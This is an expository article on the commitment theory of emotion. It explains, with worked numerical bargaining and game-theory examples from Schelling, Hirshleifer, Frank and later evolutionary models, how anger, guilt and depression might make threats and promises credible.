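# Emotions as commitments: whether anger and depression serve as threats and strikes, and what that means for human values

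## Why costly emotions look irrational, and the proposed answer

The commitment theory of emotion is a hypothesis in economics and evolutionary psychology about feelings that seem to work against the people who have them. Its supporters argue that anger, guilt and, in one version of the theory, depression change how other people behave, and that a person prone to these emotions can end up better treated than someone who acts only on calculated self-interest. The theory grew out of work on bargaining in the 1950s, and its best-known statements date from the late 1980s.

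Anger is the clearest example of the puzzle. An angry person will often accept a loss to hurt someone who has already harmed them, even though this doesn't undo the harm. *How the Mind Works* (Pinker, 1997) describes people who spend heavily on lawsuits over small sums, or who lose more in wages pursuing a refund than the product was worth. It also cites the economist Robert Frank's larger example that Britain could have given every Falkland Islander a Scottish castle and a pension for life with what it spent retaking the islands from Argentina in 1982.

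Depression is puzzling in a different way. A person with major depression stops working, avoids friends and loses interest in food and pleasure, often just when some effort would do the most good. If the trouble began with a lost job or a bad marriage, withdrawal usually makes it worse.

### What "irrational" could mean

Instrumental rationality means choosing the means that best serve one's ends. In an example from Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, someone who decides to give up smoking would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. This standard applies whatever the ends are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants a nuclear war more than anything else and knows which button will start one. If he decides to press it, his attitudes are consistent, though many philosophers would deny that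 he has any good reason to press it.

Revenge isn't necessarily irrational just because the person taking it loses something. If the angry person wants the offender to suffer, hurting the offender achieves that goal. Economists who call such behaviour irrational usually judge it by material payoff, meaning what a person gains in money, resources or reproductive success, regardless of how the person feels about it.

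Evolutionary psychologists also consider a trait's evolved function, the effect for which natural selection kept the trait. Its bearer need not want that effect. Pinker says that people feel sympathy and gratitude because these feelings helped their ancestors, not because they hope to profit. In *Adaptationism*, Cosmides and Tooby (2021) note that psychologists took their first standards of rational choice from logic, probability theory and statistics, and ask what should count as rational for animals whose minds natural selection designed.

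Arguments about whether anger is rational often run together three questions:

1. Did the disposition spread because it paid?
2. Does it pay its bearer now?
3. Does it serve what its bearer values?

Why an emotion evolved, whether it is useful now, and whether a person values it are separate questions. Among herders or street gangs beyond the reach of police, a known desire for vengeance may be a family's only protection, and Pinker thinks the emotion owes its strength to conditions like these. In a modern state, courts provide that protection, but people still want revenge. Whether an emotion benefits someone now also doesn't determine whether he values it. A man's temper may win him every quarrel at work while he longs to be rid of it because it frightens his children. Another man may ruin himself avenging his brother and still approve of what he did when he looks back calmly.

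### Tying one's own hands

The proposed answer starts with haggling. A buyer and seller usually have a range of prices that both would rather accept than lose the sale. Either could retreat from any price in that range, and each knows this about the other, so nothing in the situation itself determines where they stop. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that the advantage often goes to the side that has given up its freedom to retreat: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled seeing this happen during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

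His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, since the seller knows he would go higher. But he could first make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse it. The seller can then take $16,000 or keep the house.

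Schelling lists several limits to this trick. The seller has to know about the bet, and she must not have already committed herself to $19,000. If she can reach the third party, she can offer them a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling also briefly mentions that the trick fails if the seller is so enraged that she withholds the house out of spite, a possibility that later theories of anger take as their main subject.

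Threats raise the same difficulty. When a firm warns that it will match a competitor's price cut, it is only reporting what it would want to do anyway. But a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour would prefer not to strike, even after the employer refuses. The union can still gain by binding itself in advance to strike if refused, because it won't have to strike if the threat works. The threat must be credible, meaning that the employer expects the union to carry it out.

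Promises can fail for the same reason. A kidnapper may want to free a hostage who is willing to promise never to identify him, but neither can make the promise convincing. Schelling suggests that the hostage do something in front of the kidnapper that the kidnapper could later use to blackmail the hostage.

These are all cases of the commitment problem, in which a person would gain from being believed but will have no reason to carry out his threat or promise when the time comes. A commitment device is anything that makes him carry it out anyway.

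### Haggling with an angry seller

Suppose a seller gains from any price above $10,000 and a buyer gains from any price below $20,000. The buyer says $11,000 is his final offer and refuses to go higher.

A seller who looks only at the money accepts $11,000, because she gains $1,000 by selling and nothing by walking out. The buyer can work this out too, so he has good reason to insist on that price even if he could easily pay much more. Now suppose the seller is known to take any offer under $15,000 as an insult and leave.

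| Buyer's final offer | Seller who calculates | Seller who walks out below $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $11,000 | Accepts. Seller gains $1,000, buyer $9,000 | Walks out. Both gain nothing |
| $15,000 | Accepts. Each gains $5,000 | Accepts. Each gains $5,000 |

The buyer does best by offering the calculating seller $11,000 and the touchy one $15,000, so the touchy seller never loses her temper. He doesn't need to be sure that she would walk out over a low offer. If he puts the chance of a walk-out at *p*, the low offer is worth (1 − *p*) × $9,000 to him on average and the safe offer is worth $5,000, so he raises his offer once *p* passes 4/9, or about 44 percent.

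Her temper can also cost her money. If the buyer really has only $11,000, she gives up a $1,000 gain. If he has never heard about her temper, he makes the low offer and they both lose the sale. If he is just as proud and walks out at any price above $14,000, no deal is possible, even though a sale would have given them $10,000 to share. A seller who could fake the rage and then quietly take the $11,000 would do best, until buyers found out. The tactic therefore works only if buyers can tell real anger from a performance.

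*Emotions*, a teaching chapter on behavioural economics, uses a numerical example to show how anger can make a threat believable. A customer who has received bad service gets a payoff of −1 if he complains and 1 if he lets it go, so the company ignores his threat to complain. If anger gives him a satisfaction worth 3 from complaining, his total payoff from complaining rises to 2, although his material payoff is still −1. He now prefers to complain, and because the company expects this, it provides good service.

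### Contracts, burnt bridges and tempers

*Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, by Fessler and Quintelier, distinguishes objective from subjective commitment. A person makes an objective commitment by taking a step that attaches outside penalties to changing course or removes the alternatives altogether, such as putting savings into a retirement account with heavy penalties for early withdrawal. A gang tattoo on the face is another example, since its wearer can no longer pass as a non-member when a fight breaks out. In subjective commitment, the person values a course of action for its own sake above the alternatives, and any penalty for abandoning it is internal, chiefly painful feeling.

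Two of the bombers in the paper's title show the difference between subjective and objective commitment. One is subjectively committed because he is outraged at how his people have been treated and wants vengeance. The other is objectively committed because he has recorded a farewell video, and he and his family will be ostracized if he backs out. Damage to reputation counts as an external consequence, so a seller who walks out because she fears looking weak to other buyers is objectively committed, while one who walks out because she is furious is not.

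Other people can inspect an objective commitment, such as a contract or a burnt bridge, but they cannot see a feeling, and feelings fade and are easy to lie about. Objective commitments can be faked too (in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, the steering wheel that one throws out of the window might be a spare), but there is at least something to check. Fessler and Quintelier conclude that objective commitments should generally sway others more. This is a serious difficulty for any theory that rests credibility on emotion alone.

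They suggest a partial answer for anger. Angry people make threats and trade insults in front of an audience, and backing down afterward damages their reputation. Anger thus leads them to make an external commitment that others can see. This fits research on violent quarrels, which often start over something trivial and escalate as each man commits himself in response to the other. It also means that the audience, rather than the anger, may account for some of the deterrence.

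Fessler and Quintelier reserve the term "commitment device" for actions that people take on purpose. They do not apply it to emotions, because that would require splitting a person into a strategist and a feeler who constrains him. Frank uses the term more broadly, which suits an evolutionary theory better because, if the theory is right, natural selection supplied the device and nobody chose it. In this broader sense, an emotional commitment is a commitment device that consists of a disposition to feel and act in a certain way.

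### The three forms of the account

Schelling had already remarked in 1956 that truly vengeful people find it easiest to pretend to be vengeful. Pinker lists him among several people who independently had the idea that passions guarantee threats and promises. The others are the biologist Robert Trivers, the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, and the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Frank. The idea now has three versions.

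Anger backs threats. People hesitate to wrong someone who they expect will retaliate whatever it costs.

Guilt and gratitude make promises credible. Someone who would feel wretched after cheating, or who feels bound to repay a favour, gets offers of partnership that nobody would make to a person who cheats whenever they would gain from it.

The anthropologist Edward Hagen hypothesizes that depression works as a strike, in which the depressed person withholds the work, care and company that others rely on until they give more help.

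The claim that depression serves as a strike is the most surprising, since few depressed people would describe themselves as bargaining. Schelling noted that union officials sometimes stir up their members until the officials could not call off a strike even if they wanted to, which improves their bargaining position with management. A depression that the sufferer cannot end at will would strengthen the sufferer's position in the same way. But a strike hurts both sides from the first day, even when it succeeds, whereas anger that deters an opponent does the angry person no harm on that occasion, because no fight takes place.

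### The ultimatum game

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the commitment problem with an experiment called the ultimatum game. One person, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. The game has only one round, and the responder can't make a counter-offer.

Suppose the sum is $10 and offers come in whole dollars. Game theorists solve the game backward, starting with the responder's choice. A responder who cares only about money accepts $1, because the alternative is nothing. A proposer who foresees this has no reason to offer more than $1, and so keeps at least $9. The proposer doesn't need to find a way to commit to the offer, because the rules make the first offer final.

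A responder can make a commitment of her own before the offer by fixing the lowest amount she will accept, her refusal point. If her refusal point is $4 and the proposer knows it, his best choice is to offer $4 and keep $6. She then gets $3 more than a purely calculating responder, who gets $1. If he doesn't know her refusal point and offers $1, she turns down the dollar and gains nothing.

In a one-shot ultimatum game, a responder who rejects a positive offer can only lower her own material payoff. Her rejection suggests that she isn't simply maximizing her payoff from the game, but it doesn't show why. She may care about something other than the money, such as fairness or seeing a greedy proposer go without. She may also be acting on a disposition that benefits her in ordinary life, where people meet again and hear how others have behaved, and that persists in the laboratory.

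## How a predictable emotion makes threats and promises credible

Two economists published formal models of this idea in 1987. Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* models two people, one who acts first and one who reacts. Frank's *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* models a whole population in which people try to find partners they can trust.

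### Affection, gratitude and anger

Hirshleifer's first mover is selfish. The second mover sees what he did and can then reward him, hurt him or do nothing, and he can't respond. The question is which of her feelings would make him treat her well.

Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, distinguished affections from passions. An affection is stable goodwill or ill will towards someone, whatever that person does. A passion, such as anger or gratitude, is a response to what the person has just done.

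A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. An aunt owns an orchard, and her nephew cares only about money. If he spends the autumn running a market stall, he gets $6,000 and she gets $4,000, because much of her fruit rots. If he helps with the picking, he gets $4,000 and she gets $10,000. Their combined income is $4,000 higher if he helps, but his own is $2,000 lower.

Suppose the aunt is selfish too, and they have no contract. She can promise him a $3,000 bonus for picking, but he knows she'll have no reason to pay it once the fruit is in. She also has no reason to spend money punishing him for choosing the stall, so he chooses it.

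Now suppose she is fond of him and wants him to have a certain share of their combined money. After the harvest she gives him enough to bring him up to that share, but she can't take money from him if he already has more. If that share is half, he ends up with $7,000 of their $14,000 by picking. At the stall he ends up with $6,000 of their $10,000, which is already more than half, so she gives him nothing. He therefore picks her fruit, although he feels nothing for her.

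Hirshleifer built on Gary Becker's 1974 argument that a selfish child with a generous parent will try to raise the whole family's income, because the parent will share it. Economists call this the rotten kid theorem.

The aunt's benevolence alone will change his mind only if she wants him to have more than three sevenths of the total, or about 43 percent. If she wanted him to have a third, she would bring him up to about $4,667, and he'd still prefer the stall. Timing matters too. If she gave him $3,000 in the spring, he could take the money and run the stall anyway, ending with $9,000 to her $1,000. Hirshleifer's example of benevolence failing to win cooperation is King Lear, who hands over his kingdom to his daughters before he has to depend on them.

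She can also end up worse off than a selfish aunt if she cares too much. Hirshleifer argued that emotional people can survive in competition with selfish ones only if the emotion brings them a material payoff, not just good feelings. An aunt who wants her nephew to have 80 percent of everything gets him to pick, but she ends up with $2,800, less than a selfish aunt would have. In this family, affection leaves the aunt better off than selfishness would only if she wants him to have between about 43 and 71 percent.

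Passions such as gratitude and anger can get the nephew to pick in the orchard without any lasting fondness. A grateful aunt might give him $3,000 if he picks and nothing otherwise. If he doesn't pick, an angry aunt might spend $1,000 making trouble that costs him $2,500.

| The aunt's disposition | Nephew gets from the stall | Nephew gets from picking | His choice | Aunt ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
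| Selfish | $6,000 | $4,000 | Stall | $4,000 |
| Fond, wants him to have a third | $6,000 | $4,667 | Stall | $4,000 |
| Fond, wants him to have half | $6,000 | $7,000 | Picking | $7,000 |
| Grateful if he picks | $6,000 | $7,000 | Picking | $7,000 |
| Angry if he doesn't | $3,500 | $4,000 | Picking | $10,000 |

Anger gives her the best result because she keeps the whole $10,000. It works only because it depends on what he does. If she disliked him and made the same trouble for him whatever he did, he would get $3,500 from the stall and $1,500 from picking, so he would go to the stall.

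Anger can also work where no reward could. Suppose picking moved money from him to her, so that the total stayed at $10,000. A reward big enough to tempt him would leave him with more than $6,000 and her with less than the $4,000 she gets if he doesn't pick. A harsh enough threat would still make him pick. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, make a similar point about the ultimatum game, where a responder committed to refusing low offers gets only a bigger share of a fixed sum. They add that even commitments that damage the common good can evolve.

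Their example of a useful promise is a trust game. One player has 3 euros and can keep them or give them all to a second player, which doubles the sum to 6. The second player then returns 0, 2, 4 or 6 euros. A selfish second player would return nothing, so the first player keeps the money and the second gets nothing. But if the second player would feel bad about returning less than 4, and the first player knows it, the first player hands over the money. The first player then ends with 4 euros instead of 3, and the second with 2 instead of nothing.

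### Why the cost of a threat rarely shows

A grateful aunt has to pay $3,000 every time her gratitude works. An angry aunt pays only when her threat fails.

This makes anger look worse than it is. Suppose 95 of a hundred hot-tempered aunts deter their nephews and get $10,000 each. The other five lose their fruit, spend $1,000 on revenge and end up with $3,000, when they could have done nothing and kept $4,000. Someone who studied only the quarrels would see five women making themselves poorer for nothing. Yet the hundred aunts average $9,650, far more than selfish aunts get. Such a temper would pay as long as it deterred more than one nephew in seven.

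It also makes the theory hard to test by watching people. Nobody records the quarrels that didn't happen, and a nephew who picks fruit may do it because he likes his aunt. A better test is to vary how angry someone appears and see whether other people treat that person differently.

*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment of this kind, in which people played an online ultimatum game over one dollar. Before making an offer, the proposer received a written demand from the responder and a short video of her face. The responder was in fact an actress, who looked either angry or neutral. Proposers offered more on average to the angry responder when she demanded 70 percent, but her expression made no difference when she demanded 50 percent.

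Reed and DeScioli's explanation is that proposers already believed a demand for half, since people often reject less than that, but needed another reason to believe a demand for 70 percent. The pattern fits the theory well, because an angry face that simply frightened or upset people should have raised both sets of offers. The stakes were tiny, though. Because the angry woman was acting, the experiment also shows that a performance can work on strangers, at least once.

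### Frank's honest people and cheats

The nephew in the example has only one aunt, so he cannot choose whom to deal with. When people can choose, the emotions behind promises have an advantage over those behind threats. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that a person with money to entrust should pick a partner who feels bound to return some of it, whereas proposers in an ultimatum game would rather face responders who seldom reject offers.

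Frank gives the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes helps where people need to trust each other. His model divides people into honest types, who don't cheat a partner even when nobody could punish them, and dishonest types, who always cheat. Honesty is imperfectly correlated with a visible trait, such as blushing or posture.

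Frank also used a simpler version with numbers. Two honest partners earn 4 each. When a cheat is paired with an honest person, the cheat earns 6 and the honest person 0. Two cheats earn 2 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each person earns more by cheating, whatever the partner does, but two cheats earn less than two honest people.

Let *h* be the honest share of the population. If nobody can tell the types apart and people pair up at random, an honest person earns 4*h* on average. A cheat earns 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), or 4*h* + 2. Cheats always earn 2 more, so honest people gradually disappear, and in the end everyone earns 2.

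If everyone can see everyone else's type without effort, honest people deal only with each other and earn 4. Cheats can deal only with other cheats and earn 2, so this time the cheats disappear.

In an intermediate case, suppose that checking a possible partner's type reduces a person's payoff by 1. An honest person who checks can be sure of an honest partner and earns 4 − 1 = 3. One who doesn't check earns 4*h* on average. The two choices are equally good when 4*h* = 3, or when 75 percent of the population is honest.

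If the honest share is below 75 percent, honest people gain by inspecting others. They earn 3, the cheats they avoid earn 2, and honesty spreads. If the share is above 75 percent, honest people stop inspecting, and cheats earn more than 5. Cheating then spreads until inspection is worthwhile again, so the population settles around 75 percent honest.

The equation 4*h* = 3 describes only what honest people earn. For the mixture to stay steady, cheats must earn 3 as well. At the 75 percent mark, cheats would earn 5 if no honest person inspected their partner, and 2 if all of them did. They earn 3 if a quarter of their partners are honest people who didn't inspect, since 6 × ¼ + 2 × ¾ = 3. So some honest people must inspect and others must not. Otherwise the share of honest people would swing back and forth around 75 percent.

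The honest share of the population depends on the price of inspection. If the price is *c*, honest people are indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when 4*h* = 4 − *c*, so the population is 90 percent honest at a price of 0.4 and 62.5 percent honest at 1.5. Once the price passes 2, an honest person who inspects earns less than a cheat among cheats, and honesty dies out. Frank's short teaching note, *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, argues more generally that cheats would die out if they were born with a letter D on their foreheads, and that the harder it is to judge character, the more cheats there will be.

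Most people judge honesty from a glance at someone's face instead of paying for an inspection. This is free but often wrong, and its usefulness depends on the error rate. Suppose 75 percent of a population is honest, and 80 percent of honest people and 20 percent of cheats have an open, trustworthy manner. People with this manner deal only with each other, and everyone else works alone and earns 2. Honest people then earn about 3.4 on average and cheats about 2.7. If instead 60 percent of honest people and 40 percent of cheats have the manner, honest people average about 2.8 and cheats about 3.3. Trusting an open manner is still better than guessing at random, but it no longer keeps honest people's earnings above those of cheats.

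Laboratory results look more like the weaker case. Reed and DeScioli describe a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which players who smiled more while talking beforehand were more likely to cooperate, but the people they smiled at weren't reliably more cooperative in return (some other experiments have found that they are). *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) reports that people predicted their partners' choices better than chance, but selfish players earned more than those who cooperated when they expected cooperation. This counts against Frank's model, in which honest people should do at least as well as cheats. Frank published a reply in the same issue. Strangers in a laboratory know far less about each other than neighbours or colleagues, so the finding doesn't settle what happens in ordinary life.

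### What both models take for granted

In both models, the emotion appears when it should. The nephew would earn $4,000 from picking or $6,000 from the stall, less $2,500 if his aunt retaliates. If she retaliates with probability *p*, he picks only if 6,000 − 2,500*p* is less than 4,000, so *p* must be above 0.8. If she forgives him one time in four, *p* is 0.75 and he won't help her.

She also mustn't lose her temper with him when he has done nothing wrong. If she sometimes makes trouble for him after he has helped with the picking, trouble has to be more than 80 percentage points more likely after the stall. Someone who flies into a rage at random gives other people little reason to behave well.

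The other person also has to know about the emotion beforehand. Observability is how well others can tell a person's emotional dispositions before dealing with that person. Strictly, the 0.8 in the example is the nephew's estimate. An aunt with a terrible temper that she has never shown him gets $3,000, her worst possible result, while a calm aunt with a reputation for rage gets $10,000. Hidden tempers and false reputations are therefore a serious problem for any account of how such emotions evolved.

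Finally, the person must be unable to switch the emotion off. Once the nephew has gone to the stall, his aunt has $4,000 if she lets the matter drop and $3,000 if she takes revenge. If she could calm herself at that point, she would, and if he expected her to, he would ignore her temper from the start. Likewise, an honest person who could briefly suspend their guilt would earn 6 instead of 4.

Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that it is fair to doubt whether people can bind themselves so firmly, but they propose to set the doubt aside and look at how people behave. People reject unfair offers and return money that others have entrusted to them, so evolution seems to have somehow made them want to. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that such behaviour is impossible, but it is weaker as support for the theory, since people may have other reasons for rejecting unfair offers.

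*Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), a review of Frank's 1988 book, describes another reason why people might need feelings. People give too much weight to immediate rewards. Cheating can bring money today, while the damage to a person's reputation comes later, so it may be tempting even when it is a bad bargain over a lifetime. Guilt is also unpleasant today, so it can compete with the temptation. On this view guilt partly stands in for foresight, and a person with enough foresight would need less guilt. Collins thinks Frank gives too little credit to plain calculation, because people adjust their behaviour to the chance of getting caught.

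### When both sides have committed

Hirshleifer's argument depends on the first mover being selfish. The nephew gives way because he cares only about how much money he ends up with. If he too had a temper and hated giving in to threats, he might run the stall anyway and accept the consequences.

The problem is clearest in the earlier haggling example, where a buyer and a seller had $10,000 to divide. Suppose each would be furious at getting less than 60 percent of it. The seller then refuses any price below $16,000 and the buyer refuses any price above $14,000, so the sale falls through.

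Knowing about each other's tempers doesn't help the buyer and seller reach a deal. If a calculating seller knew that the buyer would never go above $14,000, she would settle. This seller may know it too, but she can't accept a low price, which is also what gives her power over calculating buyers. Schelling's buyer could check whether the seller had already committed herself before he placed his $5,000 bet, but people already have their tempers when they start bargaining.

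How much this matters depends on how many people are hot-tempered. Suppose everyone else is flexible, giving a hot-tempered partner the 60 percent and splitting evenly with each other. If a share *q* of people are hot-tempered, each of them earns $6,000 × (1 − *q*) on average, since they get nothing from their own kind. A flexible person earns $4,000 × *q* + $5,000 × (1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 20 percent. At that point one meeting in 25 ends in deadlock and everybody averages $4,800, which is $200 less than if nobody had a temper. Hot-tempered people do well at others' expense when they are rare, but they lose this advantage as they become more common and meet each other more often. The reverse is true of honesty in Frank's model, because honest people do best when paired with each other.

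Two people who both refuse to take less than half can still make a deal, at exactly half. This may be why anger at getting less than a fair share causes less trouble than anger at getting less than one wants. But they have to agree on what half is. If the seller thinks the buyer would pay up to $22,000, and the buyer thinks the seller would go as low as $8,000, each believes there is $12,000 to divide and insists on $6,000 of it. The seller then holds out for $16,000 and the buyer won't go above $14,000, though both are asking only for what they think is fair.

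## When natural selection would favour such emotions

The aunts, buyers and sellers in these examples already had their tempers, but an evolutionary account also has to explain how such tempers became common. A woman who turns down $3 because the offer insults her ends up $3 poorer than a calm woman who accepts it, so natural selection would seem to favour the calm one.

### Acting on feelings, competing on payoffs

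Economists study this problem with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari set out in 1992, though Becker, Hirshleifer and Frank had similar ideas earlier. In these models, people do whatever best satisfies their feelings, given what they know about each other, but selection depends only on material payoffs. Feelings that bring people more money or food spread because those people have more children or more imitators.

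A responder in an ultimatum game might get more satisfaction from rejecting $3 out of $10 than from accepting it. That explains her choice, but only the lost $3 affects her fitness. Natural selection can favour her temper only if proposers offer her more because of it.

Whether natural selection favours such emotions depends on what people can see of each other's preferences. Güth and Yaari assumed that people recognise them. For that case, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003) proved in *What to Maximize if You Must* that in almost every game, and for almost any way in which someone's feelings might depart from maximizing material payoff, some amount of that departure leaves the person better off.

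A small departure from a person's best choice does her very little direct harm, just as one step from the top of a rounded hill loses hardly any height, but it can have a larger effect on how other people behave. Suppose a departure of size *d* loses her *d*² directly and gains her 0.5*d* because others treat her differently. She comes out ahead with a departure of 0.1, which loses her 0.01 and gains her 0.05, but not with a departure of 0.6, which loses her 0.36 and gains her only 0.30.

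This is weaker support for anger than it may seem. The helpful departure from self-interest could be tiny, and it could be toward kindness rather than spite, since a little spite usually hurts in a game where a little kindness helps. But Heifetz and colleagues did refute the common assumption that selection must eventually leave only people who maximize their own payoffs. It generally doesn't when people can see each other's preferences.

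But when people meet at random and can't tell what a partner's preferences are, the advantage tends to disappear (Ok and Vega-Redondo 2001; Ely and Yilankaya 2001; Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya 2007). Ely and Yilankaya found that any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, which means that nobody could raise their own material payoff by changing only their own behaviour. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer who can't tell an angry responder from a calm one makes them both the same offer, so the angry one gains nothing from her temper and loses $3 whenever she rejects a $3 offer.

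The models usually assume that people with a given set of feelings settle into a Nash equilibrium for those feelings. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticises this assumption as an artificial limit on the strategies people might use.

### How accurately others must read a temper

Most real tempers are partly visible. A simple calculation, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows how visible a temper must be for natural selection to favour it.

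Suppose a proposer reads a responder's refusal point correctly with probability *p* and then offers her exactly that amount. Otherwise he offers *x*, his usual offer to a stranger. A responder whose refusal point is *x* gets *x* either way. An angrier responder, with a higher refusal point *m*, gets *m* when he reads her correctly. When he misreads her, he offers *x*, she rejects it, and she gets nothing, so she earns *pm* on average. She does better than the first responder only if *pm* is greater than *x*, that is, if *p* is greater than *x*/*m*.

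If the usual offer is $3 and the angry responder insists on $5, proposers have to read her correctly more than 60 percent of the time for her anger to benefit her. The threshold falls to 20 percent where strangers usually offer $1 and rises to 80 percent where they usually offer $4. Anger over one's share is therefore most useful among people who are stingy with strangers.

The formula also implies that a responder who insists on $8 needs proposers to read her correctly only 37.5 percent of the time. This assumes that proposers will offer whatever she demands, and a proposer with some pride of his own won't. The usual offer also won't stay at $3 if angry responders become common, because proposers who can't read a stranger will offer more to be safe. Calm people will then get the higher offers too, without having to reject anything.

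A proposer in this example can't leave and look for another responder. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect approach is incomplete unless it allows people's preferences to affect whom they deal with. Since proposers would rather deal with people who seldom reject offers, an angry responder who is easy to read might get better offers but fewer of them.

Heifetz and colleagues also looked at partial visibility, but only in a worked example, because the general case raised technical problems. In the first version of the example, people see each other's preferences in only some meetings. In the second, they see them with some error, and in the third, they give up some of their payoff to signal their own. Feelings that depart from maximizing payoffs survived in all three versions for almost all values of the model's parameters.

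### Hidden tempers in small groups

A temper that nobody can see in advance may still spread if groups are small. Huck and Oechssler (1998) showed this in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, using a reduced ultimatum game in which the proposer can offer either half or the smallest possible amount. Everyone plays everyone else in the group twice, once in each role. Calm people accept anything, and vengeful people reject the small offer. Players know how many people in the group are vengeful, but not which ones.

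Suppose each member of a group of ten makes an offer to every other member, with $20 at stake each time and a smallest offer of $1. If only one member is vengeful, proposers do best by offering $1, because nearly everyone will accept it. The vengeful woman rejects a dollar from each of the nine others, which costs her $9 in total and each of them $19. All nine accept her own offers, so she finishes with $171 and the others with $161 each.

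In a group of *N* people, a vengeful person who rejects low offers gives up *N* − 1 dollars and costs each neighbour $19, so she comes out ahead of them if the group has fewer than 20 members. Vengeful people then become more common. In a group of ten, once six are vengeful, every proposer does best by offering half, so the rejections stop.

The limit on group size depends heavily on how small the insulting offer can be. If the smallest offer were $4, vengefulness would spread only in groups of fewer than five. The vengeful woman also earns more only than the others in her own group. If she had been calm, everyone in her group would have earned $180, as people in completely calm groups still do. Huck and Oechssler proved that fair offers nevertheless prevail in the long run, even in a large population, if it is divided into groups that all stay below the limit.

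In groups above the limit, hidden vengefulness can persist if it is already common, but it cannot spread when it is rare. A lone vengeful person in a large, calm group does worse than the others, and her type dies out. If most members are already vengeful, nobody risks making a low offer, so being vengeful is no disadvantage and selection does not remove it.

Proposers in Huck and Oechssler's model need to know the mix of tempers in the group, though not the temper of the person in front of them. Huck and Oechssler admit that it is demanding to assume everyone knows the mix. Proposers must also be free to adjust their offers to it. When Huck and Oechssler instead fixed each person's offer and response from birth, as in ordinary evolutionary game theory, low offers won in the long run.

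### Choosing an emotion for its effects

People may also adjust their emotions to the situation they're in. In *Mental Equilibrium and Strategic Emotions*, Winter, Méndez-Naya and García-Jurado treat each player as picking an emotional state before the game. That state determines how much the player likes each possible outcome. They call a result a mental equilibrium if no player wants to act differently given their emotions, and no player could have earned more money by picking a different emotion and letting the others react to it.

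Winter and colleagues illustrate the idea with a traveller whose flight has been cancelled. If the other passengers go home quietly, he will probably stay calm. If he runs into an acquaintance who got a seat on another flight by being very firm with the staff, he will soon be really angry, because anger could now help him get a seat. They also cite an experiment with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The recipients' emotional reactions depended strongly on whether they had an incentive to react.

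That is believable, but it creates a problem for the idea that anger is a commitment. If the traveller is angry because anger helps him, he may calm down once the clerk convinces him that every flight is full. A clerk who knows this can just wait for him to calm down. Winter and colleagues insist that the emotion must be genuine, and they suggest that later models could make players keep an emotional state for several rounds.

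Their analysis of the prisoner's dilemma supports Hirshleifer's distinction between affections and passions. Suppose two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose also that a player values his partner's earnings at some fraction of his own. If that fraction is a quarter, he is just willing to cooperate with a cooperator, since 4 plus a quarter of 4 equals 5. But he is also just willing to cooperate with a defector, since a quarter of 5 equals 1 plus a quarter of 1. Anyone who cares enough about his partner to cooperate with a cooperator will therefore also cooperate with a defector, so his partner earns more by being selfish. Only players who want to do what the other does, cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors, can sustain cooperation.

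Mental equilibrium is a much less informative concept for the ultimatum game, because any division of the money can be a mental equilibrium. If the responder finds anything below 80 percent unacceptable and the proposer finds anything below 20 percent unacceptable, the responder will get 80 percent and the proposer will keep 20. The model can describe the emotions that would support a given split, but it can't explain why people so often choose an equal one.

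Mental equilibrium also depends on players being able to see each other's emotions. Winter and colleagues note that if players chose their emotions in secret, only ordinary Nash equilibria would remain. They therefore tried a version in which players sometimes misread each other. Each player is either selfish and always defects, or reciprocal and cooperates with anyone who looks reciprocal. The payoffs are as before, except that a cooperator who meets a defector loses 4. If players read each other correctly 80 percent of the time, they earn the following on average.

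| | Against a selfish partner | Against a reciprocal partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish player earns | 1 | 1.8 |
| Reciprocal player earns | 0 | 2.76 |

Reciprocal and selfish players do equally well when about 51 percent of players are reciprocal. If the more successful type grows, this mixture is a tipping point, though Winter and colleagues present it as an equilibrium. Above 51 percent, reciprocal players earn more and take over, and below it they die out. If players read each other correctly less than about 69 percent of the time, selfish players do better whatever the mixture.

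### Mimicry

When looking angry brings better offers, calm people have a reason to fake anger. Huck and Oechssler therefore doubted that people can usually tell who is vengeful.

When calm people can mimic anger, others must recognise real anger more reliably for it to be an advantage. In the example with offers of $3 and $5, suppose a quarter of calm responders can pass as angry and so receive $5. Calm responders then average $3.50, so proposers must recognise real anger more than 70 percent of the time, instead of 60, for angry responders to earn more. If half of calm responders can pass as angry, the threshold rises to 80 percent.

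Proposers will also start to doubt angry looks, though perhaps later than one might expect. A proposer facing an angry-looking responder can make a safe offer and keep $5, or gamble on a low offer that leaves him $7 if she is faking and nothing if she isn't. The safe offer pays more on average if the chance that her anger is real is above two in seven, or about 29 percent, so he can do best by giving in even when most of the angry faces he meets are fake.

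People who fake anger have an advantage over people with real tempers, because they never lose a deal by rejecting a low offer. If faking were easy, fakers would multiply until proposers stopped responding to anger.

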